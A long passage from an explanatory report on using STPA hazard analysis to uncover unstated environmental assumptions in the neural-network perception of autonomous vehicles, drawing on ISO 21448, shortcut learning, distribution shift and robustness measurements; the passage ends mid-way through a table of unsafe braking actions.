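# Can STPA loss scenarios expose flawed environmental assumptions in the learned perception of autonomous vehicles?

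## STPA, learned perception and environmental assumptions: the background

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, used to work out how a system could cause an accident before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, whereas older methods look mainly for parts that break. Its last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain what could cause a system to act unsafely.

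Autonomous vehicles are a hard case for any such analysis because they perceive their surroundings with neural networks trained on recorded examples of traffic. A trained network works reliably only while the world resembles those examples in certain ways, most of which nobody has written down. An environmental assumption is a statement about the world outside the vehicle that must be true for a component to do what the design needs. The question is whether STPA's loss scenarios can expose the assumptions that are false.

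### A case with nothing broken

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at night towards a tow-truck operator who is crossing the lane in fluorescent clothes with reflective strips. The camera, computer and brakes all work, and the software is the version the engineers approved. But the training images showed very few people dressed like this after dark. The network does not detect the operator, and the car does not brake.

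That story is invented. The closest test result comes from *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by AAA, the American motoring association, on four cars sold in the United States. AAA's engineers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed its path at a right angle. They accepted only cars with no diagnostic alert or other sign of malfunction. Dealers recalibrated the sensors on three of the cars, and Tesla said that its car, the fourth, did not need this. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it 60% of the time overall, compared with 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. The engineers also tested the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers and first responders wear. In daylight, this clothing never made avoidance worse and sometimes improved it. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance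 to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

These were driver-assistance systems in cars with a human at the wheel, so the result does not carry over directly to driverless cars. AAA tested finished vehicles and did not examine the training data. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, is a plausible explanation. Another is glare washing out the camera image, which would be a problem of optics more than of learning.

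### Why an analysis of failures passes over it

Engineers have two standard ways of linking accidents to component failures. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work down through the combinations of smaller events that could produce it, until they reach basic events such as a dead sensor. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system.

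Take a small fault tree for "the car does not brake for a person in its path". Let the camera, the computer and the brake actuator fail independently, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in an hour of driving, and let any one failure be enough. The probability of the top event is then

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3) \approx p_1+p_2+p_3.$$

If each of the three is $10^{-8}$, the answer is about $3\times10^{-8}$. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for the tow-truck operator. An FMEA does a little better, since a careful analyst would probably add a row for "detector misses a person", but nothing in the procedure leads from that row to clothing.

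In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson writes that the common loss-prevention tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their inventors assumed accidents come from component failures or from deviations that lead to them. But software does not wear out, and in her account it contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. She attributes most such losses to errors in the requirements, where either someone made an incomplete or wrong assumption about how the system would operate, or nobody provided for some state of the system or its environment.

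The tow-truck case fits the last of these descriptions well but fits "what the developers intended" rather badly. The network's failure to notice people in reflective clothing came from training. No developer intended it, and no line of code specifies it.

Failure-based tools can also record causes that are not failures. Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)*, the documentation of a commercial safety-analysis tool, describes FMEA tables and fault trees that can list limitations and environmental conditions as causes. An analyst who has already thought of reflective clothing could enter it there. To help engineers think of such causes, the tool offers a separate analysis in which they go through a list of prompt words. STPA and failure-based methods therefore differ less in what they can record than in how they lead an analyst to a cause that is not a failure.

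### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson set out at length in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, safety means enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when interactions among people, machines and their surroundings violate those constraints. This can happen even when every part works as designed, as well as when a component fails, such as a broken valve.

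The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A controller, human or automatic, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which contains what it treats as true of the process and its surroundings. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The process model then wrongly indicates that the craft has landed, so the computer disables the thrusters and the lander crashes, even though no component has failed.

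An STPA analysis goes through four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the system states that can lead to those losses.
2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the actions they send and the feedback they receive.
3. For each control action they look for the contexts in which giving it, or withholding it, would lead to a hazard; each such combination is an unsafe control action (UCA), like disabling the thrusters in mid-air.
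4. For each UCA they write loss scenarios, which explain why it would occur, or why a safe action would not be carried out properly.

The numbering of STPA's steps has changed, which can confuse readers of older studies. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, treated losses, hazards and the control structure as groundwork and called the search for unsafe control actions "Step 1". *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the usual reference for the current form.

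*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions among the causes of hazardous scenarios that STPA can help to anticipate, along with software, human confusion and missing requirements. The entry on flawed assumptions matters most for learned perception. Leveson goes further, arguing that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions on which a design's safety rested. Analysts identify those assumptions during hazard analysis if their procedure can find them.

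Her main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors during a restart, would not react with the catalyst, as tests had once shown. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. During the restart, the two substances reacted. The protection devices worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

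The Moerdijk case resembles that of a perception network in that someone checked a belief against one set of conditions, and the conditions then changed. But the belief about ethylbenzene was written down, so an engineer could have looked it up and tested it again, whereas a network's reliance on ordinary clothing is not written anywhere. Leveson's analysis is also retrospective, so it shows that a control-based account fits the accident, which is much easier than finding the flaw beforehand.

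Leveson's paper also describes a fairer trial, in which Jamal and colleagues in 2022 compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study) on a fertilizer plant. In HAZOP, a team looks for deviations from intended operation, such as "no flow". An expert HAZOP team had examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, but it missed a requirement to cut off a gas supply valve. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, unaware of the fire, then applied STPA to the same design documents. With less than half as many people and less than half the time, it anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections.

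That is good evidence that STPA can find a missing requirement in conventional automation, but it comes from one plant and one incident. This report also relies on an account by STPA's inventor, who says that very few scientific comparisons exist. The missing requirement concerned a valve, in a design that the analysts could read and ask questions about. With a trained network, much of what would normally be stated as a requirement is implicit in the choice of training data.

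### The driving chain and the operational design domain

An automated vehicle uses sensor data to drive in several stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, including objects, lanes and free space. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed, and a final stage converts these into commands to the brakes, steering and motor.

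Perception errors affect prediction and planning. If perception fails to detect a person in the lane, prediction computes no trajectory for them, and the planner computes a path that would be sensible if the lane were empty. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the usual weaknesses of the learned components: biased or incomplete training data, unpredictable reactions to new events, and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs.

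The makers of a vehicle also specify its operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they design it to drive itself. In ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) notes that "designed" in its definition of an ODD means "specified", so an ODD is a list of stated assumptions. Such a list might read "city streets, up to 60 km/h, day or night, no heavy rain". The tow-truck operator's lane satisfies every item on it, because the list does not mention clothing. A car can thus be well inside its ODD but far outside its training data, and a monitor that checks only for departures from the ODD will raise no alarm.

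### Faults and insufficiencies

Car makers divide hazards of this sort between two standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It addresses both random faults, such as a chip that burns out, and systematic faults, such as a coding error present in every copy of the software. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and look for ways the system could deviate from it.

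ISO 21448 drops that premise. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and it applies to systems that can behave dangerously while free of every fault that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example, and remarks that such causes are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. Two of the standard's terms do most of the work:

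- A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming of specification or of performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour without any part failing. The specification may be incomplete, or the technical capability may be too limited.
- A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency and so initiates the hazardous behaviour.

In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. For the tow-truck operator, the triggering condition would be headlights shining on reflective strips at night, and the insufficiency would be the network's low accuracy on people who wear them.

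The border between a fault and an insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. Outsiders also cannot always tell which kind of insufficiency is present. In June 2026 a driverless Zoox taxi drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had not been marked off with cones. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the recall report as stating that the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". It is unclear from that wording whether the software was never required to detect smoke, which would be an insufficiency of specification, or was required to and did it badly.

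ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Patel and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A hazard analysis contributes by identifying the unknown ones. However, both "known" and "expose" can refer to several degrees of knowledge.

### Name, confirm, measure

An analyst who names an assumption is only proposing it. For example, the analyst might write, "The car does not brake for a person in its path because its training data contained few night-time images of people in reflective clothing." Writing this takes some thought and some knowledge of roadside work, but it may be wrong, since the network may cope well with such clothing. ISO 21448 calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone establishes that it can initiate the hazardous reaction.

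To *confirm* an assumption is to show that the network relies on it. AAA's experiment is suited to this because it kept the car, dummy, speed and crossing the same and changed only the clothes. Where detection disappeared, that car's response at night depended on what the pedestrian wore. But the experiment tested the whole braking system, so it does not show whether the network, the sensors or the logic that decides when to brake was responsible. To confirm the analyst's claim about training data, engineers would have to examine the data, or retrain the network with more images of that kind and see whether the misses stop. Because the four cars differed so much, confirming an assumption for one car model is weak evidence about another.

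To *measure* is to estimate how often the failure of the assumption causes harm. A rough version multiplies three quantities:

$$H = \lambda \cdot m \cdot h$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often, per million kilometres, the car meets a person in reflective clothing in its path at night, $m$ is the additional chance that it fails to detect the person because of the clothing, and $h$ is the chance that such a failure ends in injury. Track tests can give a rough estimate of $m$ for one kind of crossing at one speed, but $\lambda$ and $h$ have to be estimated from road data.

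The available road data are coarse. According to Carrier Management (2025), research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has generally found that pedestrian emergency braking cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%, but has a negligible effect on dark roads. These figures come from real crashes, but they do not separate the reasons a system might miss someone at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States between 2020 and 2024. That count indicates how dangerous the work is, but not how much of the danger comes from automated detection.

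By design, the four steps of STPA do not produce a number like $H$. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its examples of acceptance criteria include one accident in a given number of kilometres. In STAMP, Leveson explains, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. The STPA guide from VTT, the Finnish research centre, covers even ranking the results in a chapter on extensions to the basic method. An analyst can therefore complete every step correctly and list reflective clothing among a hundred scenarios, without any indication of which is likely to kill somebody first.

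## How a trained perception network comes to depend on its environment

A network that detects pedestrians contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on labelled examples, computes how wrong the output is, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights can come to encode any regularity in the examples that helps reduce the error, even one that no engineer had in mind.

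### What each step of training takes for granted

The training examples depend first on where the vehicles drove. nuScenes, a public dataset common in driving research, holds 1,000 short sequences from Boston and Singapore that cover about 5 km² of city. Argoverse 2, another popular dataset, covers 17 km² in six American cities, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023). An engineer who trains a network on either dataset and deploys it elsewhere assumes that the new streets resemble the old ones in every respect that affects the network.

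Engineers then decide which frames to keep. The labelled part of nuScenes has two frames per second, about 40,000 in all, and a car waiting at a junction contributes many that are almost identical. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, thinned out their simulated driving scenes because too many showed a nearly stationary car. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, kept only clear daytime images to see how networks trained on them would perform in other conditions. Selection determines how common each situation is in training, which amounts to a guess about how common it will be on the road.

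The list of label classes reflects an assumption about which objects exist. Mahin and colleagues used four classes: car, bus, truck and person. A mattress lying in the lane belongs to none of them, so it counts as background, and training penalises a detector that reports it as one of the four. The maximum labelling distance matters too. Bader and colleagues labelled objects up to 80 m away, which is reasonable for simulated cars that never exceeded 48 km/h, but a car travelling at 130 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds.

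The loss function defines "wrong". In its simplest form, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average penalty small:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct labels, $f_\theta$ the network and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong output. A plain average gives every example the same weight. The training images of Mahin and colleagues contained 139,549 cars and 2,732 buses, or about 51 cars for each bus, so a change that makes the network slightly better on cars can lower the average penalty even if it makes the network much worse on buses. The average also gives a pedestrian in the lane the same weight as one behind a fence. Engineers can raise the penalty for cases they care about, but they must first know which cases those are.

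In augmentation, engineers add altered copies of images to the training data to train the network to ignore the alteration. Mirroring, for example, treats left and right as interchangeable, which is true of pedestrians but not of the side of the road on which people drive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, present a subtler case. Their method replaces patches of an image with clearer patches of the same class, such as a foggy piece of sky with an unambiguous one. They restricted it to surfaces such as road and sky, reasoning that patching would disrupt the shape of people and vehicles. When they applied the corresponding penalty only to people and vehicles, the score was 62.1, compared with 62.6 without the method, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

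Finally, engineers set some data aside for validation, to estimate how the network will do on examples outside the training set. The original nuScenes split separates recordings by time, but the vehicles often returned to the same streets. Lilja and colleagues found that 79.4% of its validation samples lay within 5 m of a training sample, compared with 45.0% for Argoverse 2. This overlap matters most for networks that map lanes and road edges, because they can score well by reproducing streets from the training set. On geographically separate splits, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 100. The original split was designed with moving objects in mind and is much fairer for them. Mapping researchers have started to switch to geographically separate splits, and *MapLightning* (2026) uses one by default. A bad split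 mostly hides a dependency that came from an earlier step, because it inflates the score that engineers use to decide whether the network is ready.

### Stated assumptions, data assumptions and learned dependencies

An environmental assumption can therefore sit in a document, in a dataset or in the weights, and the report uses a different term for each:

- A *stated assumption* is one that engineers have written down.
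- A *data assumption* is one that engineers build in through the way they collect, sample or label the training data, whether or not they notice.
- A *learned dependency* is a regularity in the training data on which the trained network's output in fact relies.

A study of distance estimation shows how the three can disagree. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, examined MonoDepth, a network (old by now) that estimates distances from a single camera image. Its images came from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car with rigidly mounted cameras. Geometry offers two ways to find the distance $Z$ of a car ahead:

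$$Z=\frac{f\,H}{h}\qquad\text{or}\qquad Z=\frac{f\,Y}{y}$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The left-hand formula uses the object's real height $H$ and its height $h$ in the image. The right-hand one uses the camera's height $Y$ above the road and the distance $y$ in the image between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground.

Suppose the engineers believe that the network judges distance by size. Their safety file then states the assumption that cars, trucks and people have roughly their usual dimensions. The KITTI images satisfy it. They also carry the data assumption that the ground is nearly flat and the camera keeps nearly the same height and angle, but the file omits this.

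To find out which cue mattered, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into test images and changed their size, their vertical position or both, as if the car were up to three times as far away. The network's distance estimate still followed the car's position when only that changed, though with more scatter and a slight overestimate, but it did not respond to a change in size alone. The stated assumption was therefore true but had almost no bearing on how the network estimated distance.

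The data assumption also describes the network only approximately. When the camera tilted, the network's estimate of the horizon moved 60% to 71% as far as the true horizon, depending on the test. It would not have moved at all if the network had treated the camera angle as fixed, and it would have moved the full distance if the network had corrected fully for the tilt. For illustration, suppose $f=700$ pixels and $Y=1.5$ m, so that an object touching the ground 35 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. If the car brakes and its nose dips by slightly less than one degree, everything in the image moves up by 10 pixels. With no correction, the formula uses 25 pixels and gives 42 m. With 70% correction, it uses 32 pixels and gives 33 m, which is still an error in the dangerous direction because it overestimates the distance.

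The network also needed a strong edge where an object meets the ground. When the researchers pasted in a fridge and a dog, the network interpreted both as flat road. Anyone preparing a safety file is very unlikely to write "obstacles have a dark line underneath them", or to arrive at that assumption by reading a description of the dataset.

Safety analyses sometimes list a learned dependency as a possible cause without specifying it. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) studied a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. The paper's cause tree includes a "latent learning problem" as a possible contributor. Engineers can test for that problem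 only after someone names a specific regularity in the training data, such as fresh lane paint on every suitable road.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut: a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had sorted the pictures by position.

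At least three rules classify those training images correctly: the network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favours shape, though a person would assume it was the intended rule. A test set drawn from the same source cannot distinguish the rules either, because all of them pass. The network's design affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used the position rule.

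Training often settles on a shortcut because it reduces error and nothing else. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) summarises earlier findings that networks rely more on a simple accidental feature than on an informative one if the informative one is harder to learn. For the tow-truck operator, the simple feature might be that people at night appear as dark shapes with their legs lit by headlights. That would be a good rule for most pedestrians, and bright strips across the chest would break it. (This is a guess about a hypothetical network, of the sort that an analyst would write in a loss scenario.)

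Object detectors depend on an object's surroundings. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from COCO, a general collection of photographs, on other natural backgrounds without changing the objects themselves. Across five detectors, missed objects per image rose by between 90% and 227%. Average precision fell by only 7% to 22%, partly because false detections also fell, by 33% to 61%. Pasting can leave visible traces, so the study also ranked more than 36,000 objects in unaltered photographs by how typical their surroundings were, and again found that detection depended on context. Detection worked best in moderately typical scenes and got worse towards both the least and the most typical. An analyst who writes "the detector expects pedestrians near crossings" may therefore identify a real dependency but wrongly assume that detection is best in the most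 typical scenes.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A learned dependency does no harm while the regularity behind it holds. To describe what happens when it stops holding, let $P$ be the probability distribution of images and labels in training and $Q$ the distribution in use. The expected risk of a network $f$ is its average penalty under each:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

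Training reduces an estimate of $R_P$, but people on the road are exposed to $R_Q$. A joint distribution factors as either $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the usual kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

- *Covariate shift*: $Q(x)\neq P(x)$, but $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. A car trained in daylight starts driving at night. The images look different, but an image of a person is still an image of a person.
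- *Label shift*: $Q(y)\neq P(y)$, but $Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$. A car trained mostly on main roads moves to streets around schools. Children look as they did before, and there are many more of them.
- *Concept shift*: $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$. A car moves from Boston to Singapore. For the same picture of an unmarked lane to the car's left, the correct answer changes from "oncoming traffic" to "same direction".

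Covariate shift has a textbook remedy. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the images in training and in use, then

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

so engineers can in principle train for the new conditions by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble them. The identity requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$. If the training data contain no reflective clothing at night, there is nothing to reweight. If they contain three such images, the weights on those three become enormous and the estimate is hardly worth having.

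The change most damaging to a shortcut is correlation shift, which the three formulas don't single out. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes it as a strong correlation between a label and an incidental attribute that holds in the training data but not in the test data. The attribute and the label can each stay as common as before. Suppose 10% of training frames show a person, 10% show a crossing, and these are nearly always the same frames. In a district where people cross anywhere, both shares could still be 10%, and a table listing them separately would show no change.

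### A rare condition inside a good average

Averages can conceal a dependency even without any shift. Take a detector that finds 99.02% of people in common conditions and 60% in one rare condition, and let $\pi$ be the rare condition's share of all the people encountered. The overall share of misses is

$$M=(1-\pi)\times 0.0098+\pi\times 0.40.$$

If the rare condition makes up 0.05% of the test set, $M$ is 1.0% and overall recall (the share of people found) is 99.0%. In a test with 10,000 people, five are in the rare condition. The detector misses about 100 people, including only two of those five. If it missed all five, overall recall would still be 98.97%.

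If the rare condition rises to 5% of encounters, as it might for a fleet that a city sends past roadworks every night, misses go up from 1.0% to about 2.9%, even though the weights and the recall in each condition stay the same. About two thirds of the misses now come from the rare condition, so halving the 0.98% miss rate in common conditions would lower $M$ only to about 2.5%. An engineer who had reported recall separately for the rare condition would have seen the problem at the start, but someone would first have had to think of the condition and label it. Five people are also far too few for a reliable figure.

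### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most direct measurements are for weather and darkness. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Each detector found the following percentage of labelled people.

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
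|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 45 | 40 | 34 | 39 | 25 |
| YOLOv8m | 54 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 32 |
| YOLO11m | 55 | 45 | 42 | 47 | 36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59 | 53 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| DETR | 55 | 53 | 44 | 53 | 31 |

Over all four classes, mAP fell by 50% to 63% at night. The two datasets also differ in cameras and places, so weather is not the only thing that changed between training and testing. But the fog images also come from ACDC, and mAP for people fell by only 9% to 13% in fog, compared with 35% to 49% at night, which suggests that darkness caused most of the nighttime drop. The drop for trucks at night was larger, at 73% to 91%, but is based on only 22 trucks. These are small research models that use one camera. Commercial systems train on far more data and often add radar and lidar, so the pattern across conditions is more informative than the absolute numbers.

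A network's own confidence may not reveal such a problem. Mahin and colleagues computed the expected calibration error, which compares the confidence of detections with how often they are correct. It stayed below 0.03 for the three YOLO detectors in every condition, including night. But the measure covers only the detections a network makes, so it leaves out any person for whom the network outputs nothing. Zlotnikov and colleagues similarly found that most objects missed on unfamiliar backgrounds had no valid candidate detection at all, rather than one with low confidence.

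*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested in a new city, Boston. Object detection reached 10.2 mAP, compared with 16.5 for a network trained on both cities. Bird's-eye-view segmentation scored 43.5, compared with 76.0. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the city, because the network trained on both had more than twice as much data, some of it from the Boston streets used in the test.

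*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measures the effect on the planned path. A driving network trained only on Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there, and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The average path error rose from 0.61 m in Boston to between 1.06 m and 1.32 m in Singapore. Tests of this sort compare planned paths with recorded traffic, so the collisions are not real crashes. The fivefold difference in collision rate between districts of one city suggests that an ODD should not treat "Singapore" as a single condition.

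Changing a vehicle's sensors can harm its perception more than moving it to another city. Bader and colleagues rendered identical simulated scenes through 14 camera arrangements that differed only in the cameras' number, position, angle and field of view. Three of their four networks failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one used in training. Putting an existing network in a new car model is an ordinary commercial decision, and the earlier result on camera height and pitch gives a plausible reason why it can go wrong.

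Lidar perception also depends on how the sensors are arranged. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) explains that a new mounting position changes the density of the laser points and the location of the blind spots. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe losses in performance when a detector tuned to one arrangement receives data from another.

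Camera geometry is unusual in that engineers can calculate the size of the shift before they test anything. Bader and colleagues matched each camera in one arrangement with a camera in the other and gave each pair a cost:

$$C_{ij}=\lambda_t\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert+\lambda_r\,d(r_i,r_j)+\lambda_f\,|f_i-f_j|$$

The terms measure differences in position $t$, orientation $r$ and field of view $f$, and the $\lambda$s are weights the researchers fitted to a few controlled cases. They averaged the formula's value over the matched pairs and added a penalty when the number of cameras differed. For three of the networks, the resulting distance ranked the losses on other arrangements fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the fourth, the correlation was 0.10, too low to be useful. No comparable formula exists for clothing, because nobody has listed the quantities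 that distinguish one night-time pedestrian from another.

### What larger models and wider data have changed

Adaptation to bad weather has improved much in recent years. In the standard test, networks trained with labelled clear-weather images from Cityscapes assign a class to every pixel of ACDC images. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over 19 classes. Li and colleagues list 55.4% for DAFormer, a 2022 method, and 70.4% for MIC, from 2023. Their own method reaches 75.7%, and most of its gain over MIC comes from DINOv3, the large general-purpose vision model it is built on, which was trained on unlabelled web images. Overlap for people rose from 71.3% to 77.2%, and for riders from 49.4% to 60.4%. Whole cars seem to have improved too, since night-time avoidance rose between AAA's two rounds of track tests.

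Synthetic data also helps. Qian and colleagues generated images of Singapore road layouts in the visual style of Boston, which raised detection in Boston from 10.2 to 13.1 mAP and closed nearly half the gap to the network trained on both cities. For segmentation, the same images closed less than a quarter of the gap. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) re-rendered a training set as another vehicle's cameras would have recorded it, which recovered much of the accuracy lost when the cameras changed. In ContextShift, every detector trained with changed backgrounds did better than the one trained on the plain dataset, on both original and altered photographs.

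Varied training data alone is a weaker remedy. Bader and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of six camera arrangements, keeping the total amount of data the same. On three new arrangements, the network still scored 38%, 71% and 48% below networks trained for those arrangements. Li and colleagues' method still performs poorly in severe night conditions, where it confuses sky with vegetation. Larger datasets have not removed shortcuts either. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts survive when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, and *Invisible Shortcuts* looks for shortcuts in today's large general-purpose training sets, including correlations with the camera that took the picture.

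The most successful of these remedies also require someone to identify the new condition before training begins. Li and colleagues trained with unlabelled ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night, Qian and colleagues needed video from Boston, and Embacher and colleagues needed to know the new camera positions. Developers already know to consider changes in weather, city and camera, but the same techniques can help with reflective workwear at night only after an engineer has thought to collect data on it.

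## From losses to unsafe control actions, and where the network sits in the control structure

In this section's example, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk, and a person is standing in its lane. The person could be the tow-truck operator mentioned earlier, but STPA's first three steps don't depend on what the person is wearing.

### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

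The losses in this example follow Thomas, who gives a similar list for cars:

- L-1: Loss of life or serious injury.
- L-2: Damage to the car or to objects outside it.
- L-3: The car does not complete its trip.

Hazards come next. Leveson and Thomas require only that a hazard lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. They write each one as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses:

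- H-1: The car does not keep a safe distance from a person on the road [L-1].
- H-2: The car does not keep a safe distance from other vehicles [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: The car stands in a traffic lane without needing to [L-1, L-2, L-3].

Analysts invert a hazard to get a system constraint. SC-1, derived from H-1, requires the car to keep a safe distance from people on the road. Analysts can also add a constraint for when prevention fails. SC-2, for example, requires the car to detect when it has come too close to a person and limit the harm. A constraint such as "the car must carry a thermal camera" would be premature, because it specifies a solution before analysts have worked out what can go wrong.

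Dusk is not named above. It cannot be a hazard, because it is not a state of the car and the designers cannot control it, but it falls under "worst-case environmental conditions".

The lists do not mention perception either, though it is easy to include it by mistake. *Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018) analysed lane changes by Cruising Chauffeur, a highway driving system from the supplier Continental. The first hazard it listed was that the system did not detect other traffic participants. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming component-level causes at this stage, because analysts then easily overlook less obvious ones. If the hazard is "the car does not detect the person", analysts have no reason to look for cases where the car detects the person but wrongly locates them in the next lane, or wrongly predicts that they will step aside.

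Step one also depends heavily on what the analysts already know. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a driverless car that comes too close to a pedestrian. They stress that the method contributes little to finding hazards, which the analysts have to supply at the start. This limitation hardly matters for hitting a pedestrian, which everyone would list, but it could matter for less familiar hazards of automated driving.

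### Step two: the control structure

The control structure for the example has four levels. At the top, a remote operations centre can tell the car to stop or take another route. Below it is the driving system, meaning all the software between the sensors and the commands. The driving system sends commands to the third level, the vehicle's brakes, steering and motor. These act on the lowest level, the moving car in its surroundings. Feedback travels upwards and includes the car's speed, the state of the brakes, and the positions of nearby people and vehicles.

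An arrow in this diagram means that one part can send a certain kind of information to another. It does not represent a cable, and it does not imply that the information is correct or that the receiver will act on it.

Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The driving system is responsible for braking for people in its path. Its process model must therefore include whether anyone is there and how far away they are, so it needs feedback about people's positions. This reasoning would be the same for a human driver. It specifies what the feedback must contain but not what produces it.

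Analysts usually leave sensors and actuators out of the diagram until step four. Graubohm and colleagues separated processes, sensors, controllers and actuators from the start, whereas the control structure in ISO 21448's example is very abstract. The detailed version is probably better for learned perception, because a diagram without sensors may have no box for the network, which lets analysts put off deciding where it belongs.

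### Step three: unsafe braking actions

For the brake command, the four standard types of unsafe control action (UCA) give entries such as these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
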